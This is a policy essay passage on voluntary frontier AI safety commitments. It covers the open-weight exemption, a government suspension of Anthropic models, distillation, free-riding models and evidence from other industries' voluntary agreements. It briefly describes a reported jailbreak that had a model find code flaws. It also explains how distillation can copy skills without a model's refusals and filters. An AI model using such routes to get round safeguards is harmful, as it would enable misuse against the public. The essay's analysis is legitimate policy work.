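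A review is also less useful if the reviewers lack time and staff. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* adds that the centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. These problems suggest that the framework's reviews may be poor, but they don't prove it, because other agencies also take part.

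### The exemption for open-weight models

Reports differ slightly on whom the open-weight exemption is for. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, and Ramkumar describe it as an exemption for American companies' models. The Straits Times reports that officials told American companies it would also apply to their Chinese rivals. Axios' account shows how both can be true. If a covered model has to be closed, every open-weight model is outside the framework, and the drafters don't need to mention any country.

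An exemption for open-weight models has very different effects in the United States and China. It excludes only a minority of leading American models, such as Nvidia's and the few whose weights OpenAI has published. But it excludes much of China's industry, because most of the best-known Chinese models are open-weight. These include Moonshot's Kimi K3, which rivalled top American models when it came out in July, and leading models from Alibaba and DeepSeek.

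The government's main public reason is that it wants American companies to release more open models. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said in August these models have a "tremendous role" and that a regulatory regime would strangle innovation. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argues that open-weight models also improve security, presumably because many more people can examine them and use them to build defences.

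Trade policy may matter as much. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* argues that Chinese developers have become the default choice for open-weight AI partly because American companies release such models irregularly. If so, a review that discouraged American releases would send more customers to Chinese models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration seemed more afraid of a few closed American companies dominating AI than of Chinese competition.

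Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for mandatory reviews of both open and closed models. The case for review before release is in some ways stronger for open models, because a developer can still restrict or withdraw a closed model if reviewers miss a dangerous ability.

Some developers of open models also dislike the exemption. According to Nolan, they worry that customers will prefer closed models if the government appears to have approved them. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, expects the exemption to help Chinese open-source companies.

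The objection about Chinese models is weaker than it first appears, because removing the exemption would almost certainly not bring in any of Moonshot's. The framework is voluntary, and Moonshot has little reason to hand an unreleased model to the National Security Agency. Joseph Hoefer, an AI lobbyist, told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Kimi K3 or Alibaba's Qwen. Both the firm limit and the product limit exclude these models, so removing the exemption would mostly add American models, such as Nvidia's.

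The government can also restrict the use of Chinese models in America instead of testing them. In 2025 officials considered requiring American companies that host Chinese models to guarantee the models' security and accept liability for breaches. They also considered cutting off access through the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American companies can't supply without a licence. Either measure might protect American businesses from an insecure model, but not from foreign criminals who use it against them.

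### Whether the framework is voluntary in practice

After the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic on 12 June, many observers doubted the executive order's statement that it created no licensing requirement. The two affected models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, stayed offline for 19 days.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic wrote that the department's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a *jailbreak*, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The technique was to ask Fable to read code and fix the flaws in it, and Anthropic found that other public models could discover the same flaws without a jailbreak. Anthropic was defending its own product, but the government published no technical case against it.

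Anthropic had also worked with the government to test Fable's safeguards for weeks before the launch. That cooperation didn't prevent the export controls, which weakens the idea that they were simply a punishment for staying out. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the decision arbitrary because it followed no formal testing process or agreed threshold, and says the government's motive is hard to judge because of its existing quarrel with Anthropic.

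The legal basis for the export controls was also doubtful. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog argues that access to a model fits awkwardly into export rules. A Biden administration rule would have added model weights to the list of controlled items, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025. Even so, a company that challenged the controls in court might have had to keep its best products off the market while the case was pending.

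OpenAI released GPT-5.6 two weeks after the order against Anthropic, but only to about 20 companies. OpenAI said the government had asked for a limited preview. The company said it did not think this kind of process should become the long-term default, but it accepted the delay because it thought cooperation was the quickest way to a wide release. The Center for American Progress cites a report that the administration gave OpenAI the "green light" on 8 July. *Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)* says the public got the model on 9 July.

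Accounts differ on how much control the government had over the preview. OpenAI wrote that it had shared the partners' names with the government, but Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved the partners. The index in the Protect Democracy case fits the Axios version better. The messages it lists about partners the government had cleared begin on 25 June, the day before the preview and more than five weeks before the framework was ready, though the index doesn't show which model they concerned.

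Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House's AI task force, later made the threat fairly explicit. He said the government would probably use export controls again against a company that did not "cooperate", according to the Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* The institute, a libertarian think tank, compares this to jawboning, in which officials use threats to get concessions they have no clear legal power to demand.

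Leading developers may not be able to safely refuse the voluntary review, even though no statute lets the government demand an unreleased model and a court would probably block an outright licensing scheme. Ramkumar reports that industry executives thought it would be risky to skip the review, particularly if a safety problem emerged afterwards. Large developers also have their own reasons to take part, and Just Security adds that the scheme could make them harder for small rivals to challenge.

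The framework is probably close to compulsory for the three leading American developers. This makes them more likely to submit their closed models, but it doesn't widen the framework's scope. The same pressure has little effect on Moonshot, and an American company can legally avoid the review by publishing its model's weights, which is the one form of release it can't reverse. Few companies would do this with their best model, because they would lose much of the income from selling access.

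### How downloads move capability out of coverage

A coverage gap matters more if customers can easily switch to models that the commitments do not cover. When a developer publishes a model's weights, cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft can offer the model to their own customers. The Manhattan Institute explains that competition among these hosts pushes the price towards the cost of computing. A user who finds a covered model too expensive, too strict or suddenly unavailable can therefore get a cheap alternative from several suppliers.

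The shutdown of Anthropic's models gave businesses a reason to consider open models. De Mooy notes that universities, banks and health systems learned without warning that the government could switch off a supplier they depended on. Businesses that run a downloaded model don't face that risk. It would be useful to know how many customers switched during the 19-day shutdown, and how many of them chose an open model over OpenAI or Google.

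This kind of leakage can make matters worse as well as limit the benefits. The Manhattan Institute reports that independent tests found Chinese open-weight models far easier to jailbreak than American ones. In the earlier example, the covered models score 90 for resistance to misuse and the others score 20. If stricter rules lead a quarter of the covered models' users to switch to the others, the covered share falls from 80% to 60% and the average score falls from 76 to 62. Even if the signatories then improved their safeguards enough to score 100, the maximum, the average would rise only to 68.

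Governments can do little once copies of an open-weight model have spread. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can help, but only at the right points in the chain. Before publication, a government can deal with one developer or with the companies that supply its chips. The framework's exemption removes that opportunity for American open-weight models.

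### How distillation moves capability out of coverage

A closed model's abilities can also spread through distillation, even if nobody steals its weights. American companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones, but distillation becomes leakage when a developer outside the commitment trains its own model to imitate answers collected from a signatory's model.

Suppose that a developer outside the commitment buys 500,000 answers from Larkspur, the invented signatory, and that each question and answer together come to 2,000 tokens. That is a billion tokens of training data. If the buyer already has a model with 70 billion weights, the rule of thumb for training compute gives:

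6 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^9 = 4.2 × 10^20 operations

Larkspur used 3.6 × 10^25 operations to train its own model, about 86,000 times as many. The buyer's original model also required compute, and half a million answers wouldn't reproduce everything Larkspur's model can do. But the extra step uses so little compute that it would fall below any plausible compute threshold.

The buyer could end up with a model that has many of the same skills as Larkspur's but few of the protections. Larkspur may have trained its model to refuse dangerous requests, but the buyer's model will learn to do this only if the buyer includes refusals in the training data. Larkspur's other protections, such as filters and staff who watch for suspicious accounts, are not part of the answers.

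However, the filters also limit what the buyer can copy. If they stop Larkspur's model from explaining how to make a nerve agent, the buyer can't collect those explanations. Distillation is therefore likely to spread general skills, such as programming and mathematics, more easily than the specific knowledge that developers block. This is less reassuring for cyberattacks, because attackers need much the same skills as good programmers.

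American officials have accused Chinese developers of doing this. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, said that Moonshot had improperly extracted data from American models and illegally acquired advanced Nvidia chips. On 8 September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

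Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) reports that Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with American officials in July. The practice is indeed common and not in itself illegal, but it can break a contract, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service restrict customers from using their models' answers to build competing products.

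The two sides also disagree about how much distillation matters. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the American view is right, signatories could considerably delay the spread of dangerous abilities by controlling who can buy their models' answers in bulk. Otherwise, Chinese developers would still reach the same abilities by themselves a little later.

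The White House commitments of 2023 do not address distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's answers. They commit companies to protecting unreleased weights, but a developer that distils a model never touches its weights and usually waits until the model is on sale. Signatories can watch for customers who send unusually many questions, and they can hide the model's intermediate reasoning, which is valuable training data. Both measures have drawbacks, because a researcher running a large experiment can look much like a competitor collecting answers, and honest users often want to see how a model reached its conclusion.

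## Why firms free-ride

Some coverage gaps come from the wording of a commitment, but others arise because companies that could sign would rather not. A company can benefit from its rivals' safety precautions and still prefer not to take them itself. This is called *free-riding*. A company can also free-ride by signing a commitment and not keeping it.

### Six firms and one safeguard

Suppose six equal firms can each adopt a safeguard, such as outside testing before release. It costs the adopter 10 and gives every firm, including the adopter, a benefit of 4, perhaps because a scandal that would hurt the whole industry becomes less likely.

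Suppose six firms are each deciding whether to adopt a voluntary safety commitment. Each adoption costs the adopter 10 and benefits every firm, including the adopter, by 4. A firm that adopts alone gets 4 − 10 = −6. If all six adopt, each gets 24 − 10 = 14, but a firm that doesn't adopt when the other five do gets 20. Whatever the others do, a firm is 6 better off if it doesn't adopt, so if each firm decides separately, none adopts and each gets 0.

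| Adopters | Each adopter gets | Each other firm gets | All six together get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −6 | 4 | 14 |
| 2 | −2 | 8 | 28 |
| 3 | 2 | 12 | 42 |
| 4 | 6 | 16 | 56 |
| 5 | 10 | 20 | 70 |
| 6 | 14 | – | 84 |

Now suppose the firms can sign an agreement, and the signatories go ahead only if adopting leaves them better off than if nobody did. The usual way to work out how many will sign comes from *On the stability of collusive price leadership* (d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues, 1983), which studies cartels. Cartel members hold back output to raise the price. Firms outside the cartel sell at the same high price without holding back, so they earn more than the members. The paper quotes the economist George Stigler's observation that firms give the promoter of a merger "almost every encouragement, in fact, except participation".

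A group is stable if no member would do better by leaving and no outsider would do better by joining. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) studies treaties that must be stable in this sense because no outside authority can enforce them.

In the six-firm example, a group of three passes both tests. Each member gets 2 but would get nothing by leaving, because the other two would lose 2 each if they continued and so would stop. An outsider gets 12 and would get only 6 by joining.

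A group of four signatories is unstable. Each member gets a payoff of 6, but a firm that leaves gets 12, because the other three still gain by keeping the commitment. Groups of five and six are unstable for the same reason. Three firms therefore sign and three free-ride, and the industry's total payoff is 42 out of a possible 84.

McEvoy, Murphy and colleagues (2008), in *The Problem of Maintaining Compliance within Stable Coalitions*, calculate the size of a stable coalition in models like this one by dividing the cost by the benefit and rounding up to a whole number. Here 10 ÷ 4 is 2.5, so a stable coalition has three members.

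That formula doesn't include the number of firms in the industry, so with twenty firms the stable group would still be three, and the industry would get only 15% of the possible gain. Barrett similarly concludes that self-enforcing treaties achieve little when many countries share the problem. Frontier AI has few leading developers, so cooperation has rather better prospects there than on climate.

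The arithmetic doesn't determine which three firms sign. An outsider gets six times as much as a member, so each firm has a reason to wait for three others to sign first, and if they all wait, there is no agreement.

### Minimum participation clauses

A *minimum participation clause* makes an agreement binding only once a stated number of parties have joined. In the example, an "all six or none" clause appears to solve the problem. A firm gets 14 if it signs and nothing if it refuses, so every firm should sign.

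The weakness is that the other five firms may not give up if the sixth refuses. Each would get 10 by going ahead without it and nothing by giving up. If they can change their minds, they will go ahead, and the firm that refused will get 20. A firm that expects this will refuse. According to *International Climate Change Agreements*, part of a 2001 assessment by the IPCC, the United Nations' climate science panel, threats to give up lack credibility in the vast majority of cases. It suggests that the clauses may do more to coordinate parties than to deter free-riding. In the six-firm example, a minimum of three would be credible, but three firms would sign even without it.

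Firms that hope to free-ride may still vote for a high minimum number of adopters. If a firm thinks it is as likely as any other to be an adopter, then with three adopters it has an even chance of getting 2 as an adopter or 12 as a free-rider, an average of 7. With six adopters, it would be sure of 14. Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2009) model this choice in *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties* and find that self-interested parties will agree to a binding minimum, though not necessarily one that includes everybody.

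McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund (2011), in *The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, tested the idea in a laboratory with groups of six people. Each contribution cost the contributor 10 and gave every player about 4.5, close to the numbers above. Players first voted on a minimum number of members and then decided whether to join. They chose a minimum of six in 86 of 120 rounds, and all six joined in 82 of those 86.

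That rate is high, but the laboratory's software enforced the threat. If one player refused, the other five could not go ahead without them. The experiment therefore shows that people will accept an all-or-none rule that they can't escape, whereas companies in a voluntary agreement can usually escape such a rule by renegotiating.

In another version of the game, contributions beyond the third were worthless, so the best outcome was for three people to contribute and three to free-ride. Players chose a minimum of three members in 59 rounds, but the group formed in only 28 of them. Many players refused to join even when that left everyone with nothing extra. In the sessions with equal payoffs, a player who did this gave up a gain of 3.5 to stop each free-rider from gaining 13.5.

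McEvoy and colleagues explain these refusals as a dislike of unequal outcomes. Executives answer to shareholders, so they may be less willing to pay for fairness. But if they resent free-riders in the same way, even the stable group of three could fail to form. In a separate experiment, Gerber, Neitzel and Wichardt found that relaxing a rule that everyone must join didn't lead more groups to reach an agreement. A convener who accepts a partial list of firms in the hope of getting some agreement may therefore gain less than expected.

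### Unequal firms and lost customers

Real firms differ in how much they have to lose. Suppose one of the six is much larger and gains 12 from each adoption instead of 4. It will adopt even if no other firm does, because 12 exceeds the cost of 10. Delmas and Keller (2005) trace this point to the economist Mancur Olson, who noted that some firms will willingly provide a shared benefit if they receive enough of it themselves.

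By the same arithmetic as before, three of the five smaller firms can still form a stable group, so four firms adopt in all. Inequality helps in this case, but the large firm can't bring in the last two by threatening to stop, because they know it would carry on. An AI developer that has built its business on a reputation for safety may have the same difficulty bargaining with its rivals.

The example so far has left out competition for customers. A safeguard that delays a launch or makes a model refuse more requests could send some customers to a rival. Suppose that each outsider takes business worth 1 from every adopter. With three adopters and three outsiders, each adopter loses 3, which turns its gain of 2 into a loss of 1. With four adopters, each still comes out ahead, because it gains 6 and loses only 2 to the two outsiders. The smallest workable agreement therefore rises from three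 firms to four.

If competition were so strong that a single outsider could take business worth more than 10 from each adopter, the other five would lose by keeping to the agreement without it. The threat behind "all six or none" would then be credible, and each firm would have a reason to sign. But one firm that would never sign could prevent the whole agreement. For American developers, that firm might well be Chinese. When a company cites its rivals as a reason not to slow down, it could be making an excuse or describing this situation accurately, depending on how many customers it would lose.

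### Accidents and laws that affect every firm

The benefit of 4 in the model could come from a shared reputation. *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003) describes a problem that Lenox, Andrew King and Michael Barnett call the *reputation commons*. If outsiders can't tell careful firms from careless ones, they blame the whole industry for one firm's accident. After a leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, other chemical companies' shares fell too.

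Suppose that a serious accident at any firm costs each of the six firms 200, and that the safeguard lowers the adopter's chance of an accident by two percentage points. Each adoption is then worth 2% × 200 = 4 to every firm, as in the original model. Because the firms share a reputation, each has a reason to want the others to be safe, but each is still tempted to let the others pay for the safeguard.

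If the public could identify who was at fault, the responsible firm might lose 600 and the others nothing. The safeguard would then be worth 12 to the firm that adopted it, so each firm would adopt it without any agreement. Lenox suggests that governments could move industries in this direction by publishing reliable data about each company. AI companies are probably somewhere between these cases. The planned European proceedings over escaped models concern only the two developers involved, but a disaster could easily lead to rules for every developer.

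*Banks' Reputation Commons* recounts a study of American brewing in which the number of breweries grew in states next to one that had banned alcohol. When too many neighbouring areas introduced bans, the number of local breweries fell, because the bans threatened the legitimacy of the whole trade. The remaining breweries could gain from restrictions on other firms only while the industry's reputation held up.

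An expected law can also hold a group together. Suppose Congress will pass a law costing every firm 8 unless at least four firms adopt the safeguard. A firm that leaves a group of four would now get 12 − 8 = 4, which is less than the 6 it gets by staying, so it stays. Dawson and Segerson's *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* finds a similar result for an industry that faces a pollution tax if it misses a voluntary target. Some firms join and others still free-ride, but the industry as a whole prefers this to the tax. Firms that expect no law, whatever they do, have little reason to respond to the threat.

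*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) proposes requiring frontier AI developers to buy insurance, with the insurer policing safety for the whole industry. The paper argues that this could raise profits as well as safety by preventing an accident that would destroy public trust in AI. Because the insurance would be mandatory, firms could not stay out.

### Restraint without an agreement

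Each firm in the six-firm model decides only once, but real developers can watch one another and respond, which may be enough to produce some restraint. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continually choose how fast to develop AI. The paper follows a September 2026 call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow frontier AI development so that safety research could catch up. The leaders of several rival companies supported the call.

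In one model of two competing firms, safety research advances at a fixed rate. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each firm earns more as its own capability grows and less as its rival's does. The firms can race at full speed or pace themselves by keeping level with safety research.

As a simplified example, suppose that both firms' profits grow by 10% a year if they race ahead of safety research and 5% a year if they keep pace with it, and that racing carries a constant yearly risk of disaster. Keeping pace is better for both only if that risk is at least about 5%. Even a risk that high isn't enough to make either firm slow down, because each could still gain by pulling ahead of the other.

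Fudenberg and Koh find that when the risk is low, firms can sustain only racing. At intermediate levels, they can sustain either racing or pacing, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. When the risk is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and self-interested firms can pace without government help. Faster safety research and greater patience also make pacing easier to sustain.

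These results assume that each firm can see what the other has built. If a firm can hide its progress until release, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes cheating more attractive. Commitments that begin only at public release are weaker for this reason too. The model also has only two firms. With six, each would have more rivals to watch and would bear a smaller share of the blame for speeding up, so restraint would probably be harder to maintain.

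### Rewards that only members get

A convener can also give firms an incentive to sign. *Green Clubs* (Potoski and Prakash, 2013) compares voluntary environmental programmes to clubs, which give members a shared benefit that outsiders can't get. Cleaner air doesn't count, because outsiders breathe it too. For a safety commitment, the benefit might be a trusted label or easier treatment by regulators.

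In the six-firm model, the reward for adopting the safeguard must be greater than 6 for every firm to adopt it. With a reward of 7, an adopter in a group of six gets 21, while a firm that leaves gets 20. A smaller reward can reduce adoption. A reward of 3 has the same effect as cutting the safeguard's cost from 10 to 7. Two firms can then gain by adopting without a third, so the stable group shrinks from three to two. This shrinkage depends on firms calculating exactly when the others would give up, so it would be unwise to rely on it in practice. The need for a large reward is more robust because it applies whatever the other firms do.

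Existing AI commitments offer some rewards of this kind, such as the EU Code's lighter paperwork and a possible advantage in selling to American agencies. Public praise is a weaker reward because customers have to know which companies signed and care enough to pay more. Potoski and Prakash point out that customers can free-ride too. Someone who wants safer products may hope that other buyers will pay the higher price.

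Strict standards make a label more valuable but discourage firms from joining. A programme that cuts pollution by 10 units at each of five firms achieves less than one that cuts it by 3 units at each of 20. A larger membership also makes the label better known, but if every firm has the label, it no longer identifies the careful ones. Nash found that government programmes with the most generous regulatory benefits tended to have the fewest members, and linked this partly to how agencies designed the programmes. An agency that offers substantial relief from its rules will probably ask a lot of firms in return.

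Firms may also worry that the organiser will tighten the terms after they have joined, when leaving would be embarrassing. This could matter for the White House accord, whose shared standards don't exist yet. Conversely, the organiser could quietly weaken the standards once people trust the label. Potoski and Prakash suggest giving outsiders a say in the rules or requiring a large majority to change them.

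### Staying out and signing without complying

The stability tests assume that everyone who signs a commitment keeps it, which is doubtful if nobody checks. In the group of three, a member that secretly skips the safeguard gets 8 instead of 2, and each honest member loses 2 without knowing why. Leaving openly would have earned it nothing, because the others would have stopped using the safeguard too. Secret non-compliance can therefore tempt firms that would never withdraw.

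Lenox sorts firms by whether they join a programme and whether they do what it asks:

| | Joins | Stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the precautions | Leader | Loner |
| Does not take them | Laggard | Free-rider |

Laggards are free-riders in the broader sense because they benefit from precautions that others pay for. They can do more damage than firms that stay out, since they receive the rewards of membership and make the label less trustworthy. *The Design of Voluntary Agreements in Oligopolistic Markets* (Brau and Carraro, 2011) describes a climate programme for American electricity companies in which some companies achieved substantial results and others offered only "symbolic cooperation".

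Pressure to join can make this worse. If a government rewards signing without checking conduct, firms that would have stayed out have a reason to sign and do nothing. In the example with a reward of 7, a member that cheats undetected gets 27, while an honest member gets 21. Barrett (2008) argues in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that a treaty has to enforce both participation and compliance, and the same is true of a commitment between companies.

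An agreement can survive the cost of auditing its members. In the six-firm model, a firm saves 6 by cheating, so a fine of 12 deters it if auditors check at least half the members. If these audits cost each member 2.5, the cost of adopting rises to 12.5 per firm. Three firms could then no longer break even, so the stable group grows from three to four.

McEvoy and colleagues tested this prediction in their 2008 experiments and found the opposite. When members had to pay for enforcement, groups formed less often, and many members cheated even though the expected fine made cheating unprofitable. Results improved considerably when the rules required everyone to join, mainly because more groups formed. Compliance within groups hardly changed, so commitments may need stricter enforcement than the theory implies.

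Whether a commitment covers whole firms or particular models affects which form of free-riding is easier. When it covers whole firms, the main way to free-ride is not to sign, because a signatory can't avoid the duties by renaming or reclassifying a model. The public can at least see which companies haven't signed. A signatory can still comply superficially, for example by creating a safety team that has no power to delay a launch.

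When a commitment covers only certain products, a company can sign it and avoid its obligations by arguing that its models fall outside the definition. This may not break the promise, but it has much the same effect. The risk is greater when companies judge themselves. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) objects that AI laboratories define safety, assess whether they have met their own standards, and interpret the results.

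When a commitment applies only in certain jurisdictions, a company can avoid it by withholding its product there or moving elsewhere. Few companies will give up a large market to avoid a modest duty, so they are more likely to stay and comply poorly, or to take precautions only for customers there.

### Refusals that reflect disagreement

A company may refuse to sign for reasons other than free-riding. It may think that the safeguard doesn't work, that the text covers the wrong models, or that it can reduce the same risk better another way. Meta gave similar reasons for rejecting the EU Code. But a free-rider would also have an incentive to give such reasons, so a company's explanation is weak evidence of its motives by itself.

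A firm's conduct is better evidence of whether it is free-riding. A firm that dislikes an agreement and doesn't sign it, but takes the precautions anyway, is what Lenox calls a loner. It bears the cost, and may have stayed out to avoid being associated with laggards. If Microsoft and Amazon, which did not sign the White House accord, hired independent safety auditors, it would be hard to accuse them of leaving that cost to others. This test works less well for the EU Code, because the law requires most of the same precautions anyway.

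A company's response to a change in the terms can also help show whether it is free-riding or doubts the commitment's value. Suppose a firm believes each adoption is worth only 1 to it instead of 4. It would expect 6 − 10 = −4 if all six firms adopted, so a promise that every rival would join wouldn't persuade it. A free-rider in the original model would accept a binding all-or-none agreement, because it would get 14 instead of nothing. A convener could ask a company that refuses whether it would sign if its main rivals did, and what wording it would accept if they didn't.

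xAI's decision to sign only the safety chapter of the EU Code fits disagreement better than a flat refusal would, although the copyright chapter it objected to may also have been the expensive one. A company can both disagree with a commitment and want to avoid the expense, and its executives may sincerely come to believe arguments that save them money.

Rewriting a badly written clause can bring in a company that objects to it, often without making the commitment less safe. Making the same concession to a free-rider weakens the duties of all existing signatories, and the free-rider may still prefer to stay out.

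## What other industries' voluntary agreements show

Economic models predict that some firms will stay out of a voluntary agreement and that others will join but do little. Older industries provide evidence of how often this happens, because some of their agreements lasted many years while governments separately collected data on pollution and violations. Chemical companies, factories, carmakers and DNA manufacturers have each tried an agreement with a different kind of scope.

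### Responsible Care: whole chemical companies

American chemical makers launched Responsible Care in 1989, five years after the Bhopal disaster. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Polls suggested that most people did not distinguish between chemical companies.

Every member of the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main trade body, had to adopt its Responsible Care programme, usually at all its plants. Members accepted ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices, but the codes did not specify how much pollution to cut. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), point out that a company could satisfy the pollution code by redesigning a production process or by using less office paper. Companies assessed their own progress each year, and the association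 had never expelled one for falling short.

King and Lenox studied 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. Only 130 of the firms were members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary program, in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants. Nonmembers were typically smaller, less well known and less dependent on chemicals.

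American law already required plants to report their toxic emissions. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, then predicted each plant's emissions from its number of employees and branch of the industry. A plant that emitted more than predicted counted as dirty. By this measure, members were dirtier than other firms when the programme began. They may have joined because they had more to gain from advice on cutting pollution, or from the protection membership offered against critics and lawsuits.

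Members then improved more slowly than non-members. To remove lasting differences between firms, King and Lenox also compared each firm only with itself over time, and the effect of membership was no longer statistically significant. That test relied on the few firms that joined or left after 1990, so it had limited statistical power. The study is good evidence that Responsible Care did not speed up its members' improvement, but weaker evidence that it slowed that improvement.

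The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period. Non-members began to improve faster after 1990, while members kept improving at about the same pace as before. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped by drawing critics' attention to the companies outside it. If so, a simple comparison of members with non-members would understate its benefits.

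Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, used a larger sample of 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms, from 1988 to 2001, to separate the effect of membership from companies' reasons for joining. Their working paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, explains the method with the example of Dow Chemical. Political pressure on a plant in New Jersey might make Dow more likely to join. If Dow joins, its Louisiana plant also becomes a member, for a reason unrelated to Louisiana. Researchers can use such cases to estimate the effect of membership itself on a plant. The method works only because the programme covered whole companies, and it assumes that a cleaner process in New Jersey does not spread to Louisiana.

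Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so membership set the average plant back between three and four years. This result is worse than King and Lenox's and suggests that some companies used membership as a substitute for cutting pollution.

### What outside certification changed

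In 2002 the association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, announced that outside auditors would have to certify members' management systems. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) shows the industry using the reform to answer King and Lenox, on the grounds that a modernised system had replaced the codes they studied. King later said that a federal government report credited the research with a direct role in improving the programme, according to Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*

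Certification became mandatory for members in 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. It compared the change in members' emissions after 2005 with the change at other chemical plants and found no discernible effect of certification. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) looked at 1,136 plants over the same period and found no significant effect on accidents either.

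Many people had blamed the programme's failure on the lack of outside checks, but adding them did not produce a clear improvement. The audits may still have had some effect, since a small improvement could be hard to detect. The auditors certified that a company had a system for managing pollution but did not require it to emit less.

### ISO 14001: one site at a time

ISO 14001 is an international standard for managing an organisation's effects on the environment. The International Organization for Standardization launched it in 1996, and a company can choose which of its plants to certify. A plant has to review its environmental practices, draw up a plan, assign responsibilities, and prepare to correct problems. Outside auditors normally check these arrangements and return every year, although a company may instead declare for itself that it meets the standard.

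Cost is one reason to certify only some plants. Potoski and Prakash's *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005) cites estimates of $25,000 to more than $100,000 per plant, so a company with ten plants could spend $1 million. A company might also certify only its best plants and advertise the result. But Honda said that all its major plants met the standard, and Ford required even its suppliers to obtain certificates.

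Potoski and Prakash studied 3,709 American plants with substantial air pollution, of which 151 (4%) had certificates by the end of 2001. They measured the share of months in 2000 and 2001 in which regulators listed each plant as breaking clean air rules.

Simply comparing certified plants with uncertified ones could overstate or understate the effect of certification, because well-run plants might find it easy to get certified and plants in trouble might want certification to repair their reputation. Plants that had broken the rules some of the time were more likely to get certified than those that had always or never broken them. Frequent inspections and better-educated neighbours also made certification more likely.

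Potoski and Prakash dealt with this *self-selection* in two steps:

1. They estimated how likely each plant was to seek a certificate, using its size, past violations, inspections and emissions, along with its neighbourhood and state policies.
2. They estimated the effect of certification on later violations, adjusting for the plant's record and for hidden traits that seemed to influence both joining and breaking the rules.

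The second step works best with a variable that affects whether a plant joins but does not otherwise affect its compliance. Potoski and Prakash used past emissions, arguing that American air rules mostly specify equipment and paperwork rather than how much a plant may emit. That choice is debatable, because a plant with higher emissions may also have more equipment that can fail. They report that their results do not depend on it, but without past emissions the adjustment relies on a statistical assumption about the hidden traits.

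The paper concluded that certification cut the time a plant spent in violation by about 7 percentage points, or 25 days a year. Most of this effect comes from statistical adjustment, since the unadjusted averages are 11.4% of the time for certified plants and 12.5% for the others, a difference of only four days a year. Even those averages look unreliable, because the paper also gives 11.4% as the average for the whole sample, 96% of which had no certificate.

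The study would also miss problems that a company moved between its own sites. If a company shifted a troublesome process from a certified plant to an uncertified one, the certified plant would improve, and certification would look effective even if the company broke the rules as often as before. This ability to move problems elsewhere is the main weakness of a commitment that lets a company choose which sites to certify.

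Potoski and Prakash suggest that yearly outside audits explain why ISO 14001 worked when the early Responsible Care programme did not. Later research on Responsible Care weakens that explanation. Another possibility is that audits are better at helping a plant follow existing law than at making it go further. But Prakash and Potoski's *The Voluntary Environmentalists* reports that certified plants also pollute less on average, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

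### The carmakers' agreements: the average car sold in Europe

In July 1998 the European Automobile Manufacturers' Association (ACEA) promised to reduce the average carbon dioxide emissions of its members' new cars to 140 grams per kilometre by 2008, 25% below the 1995 level of about 186. The European Commission's *Implementing the EC strategy to reduce CO2 emissions from cars* (1998) includes the text of the commitment. The commitment covered passenger cars that ACEA's members sold in the EU, but no individual car or company had to reach 140.

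The promise was voluntary only in a limited sense. *Beyond Voluntary* (Milor, 2025) reconstructs the negotiations from the archives of the French carmaker PSA. The industry first offered a weaker target, which the Commission rejected as little more than business as usual. In February 1998 the Commission showed the companies its first ideas for a law, including financial penalties and sales bans. ACEA offered 140 g/km three weeks later.

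The archives also show that the target was collective because the makers of large German cars feared that separate targets would single them out as "black sheep". In 1995, Porsche's cars emitted 76% more per kilometre than PSA's. While preparing the earlier offer, the chief executives had agreed how to divide the effort and hid this from the authorities. Under the final agreement, the Commission's progress reports could not refer to individual companies' results.

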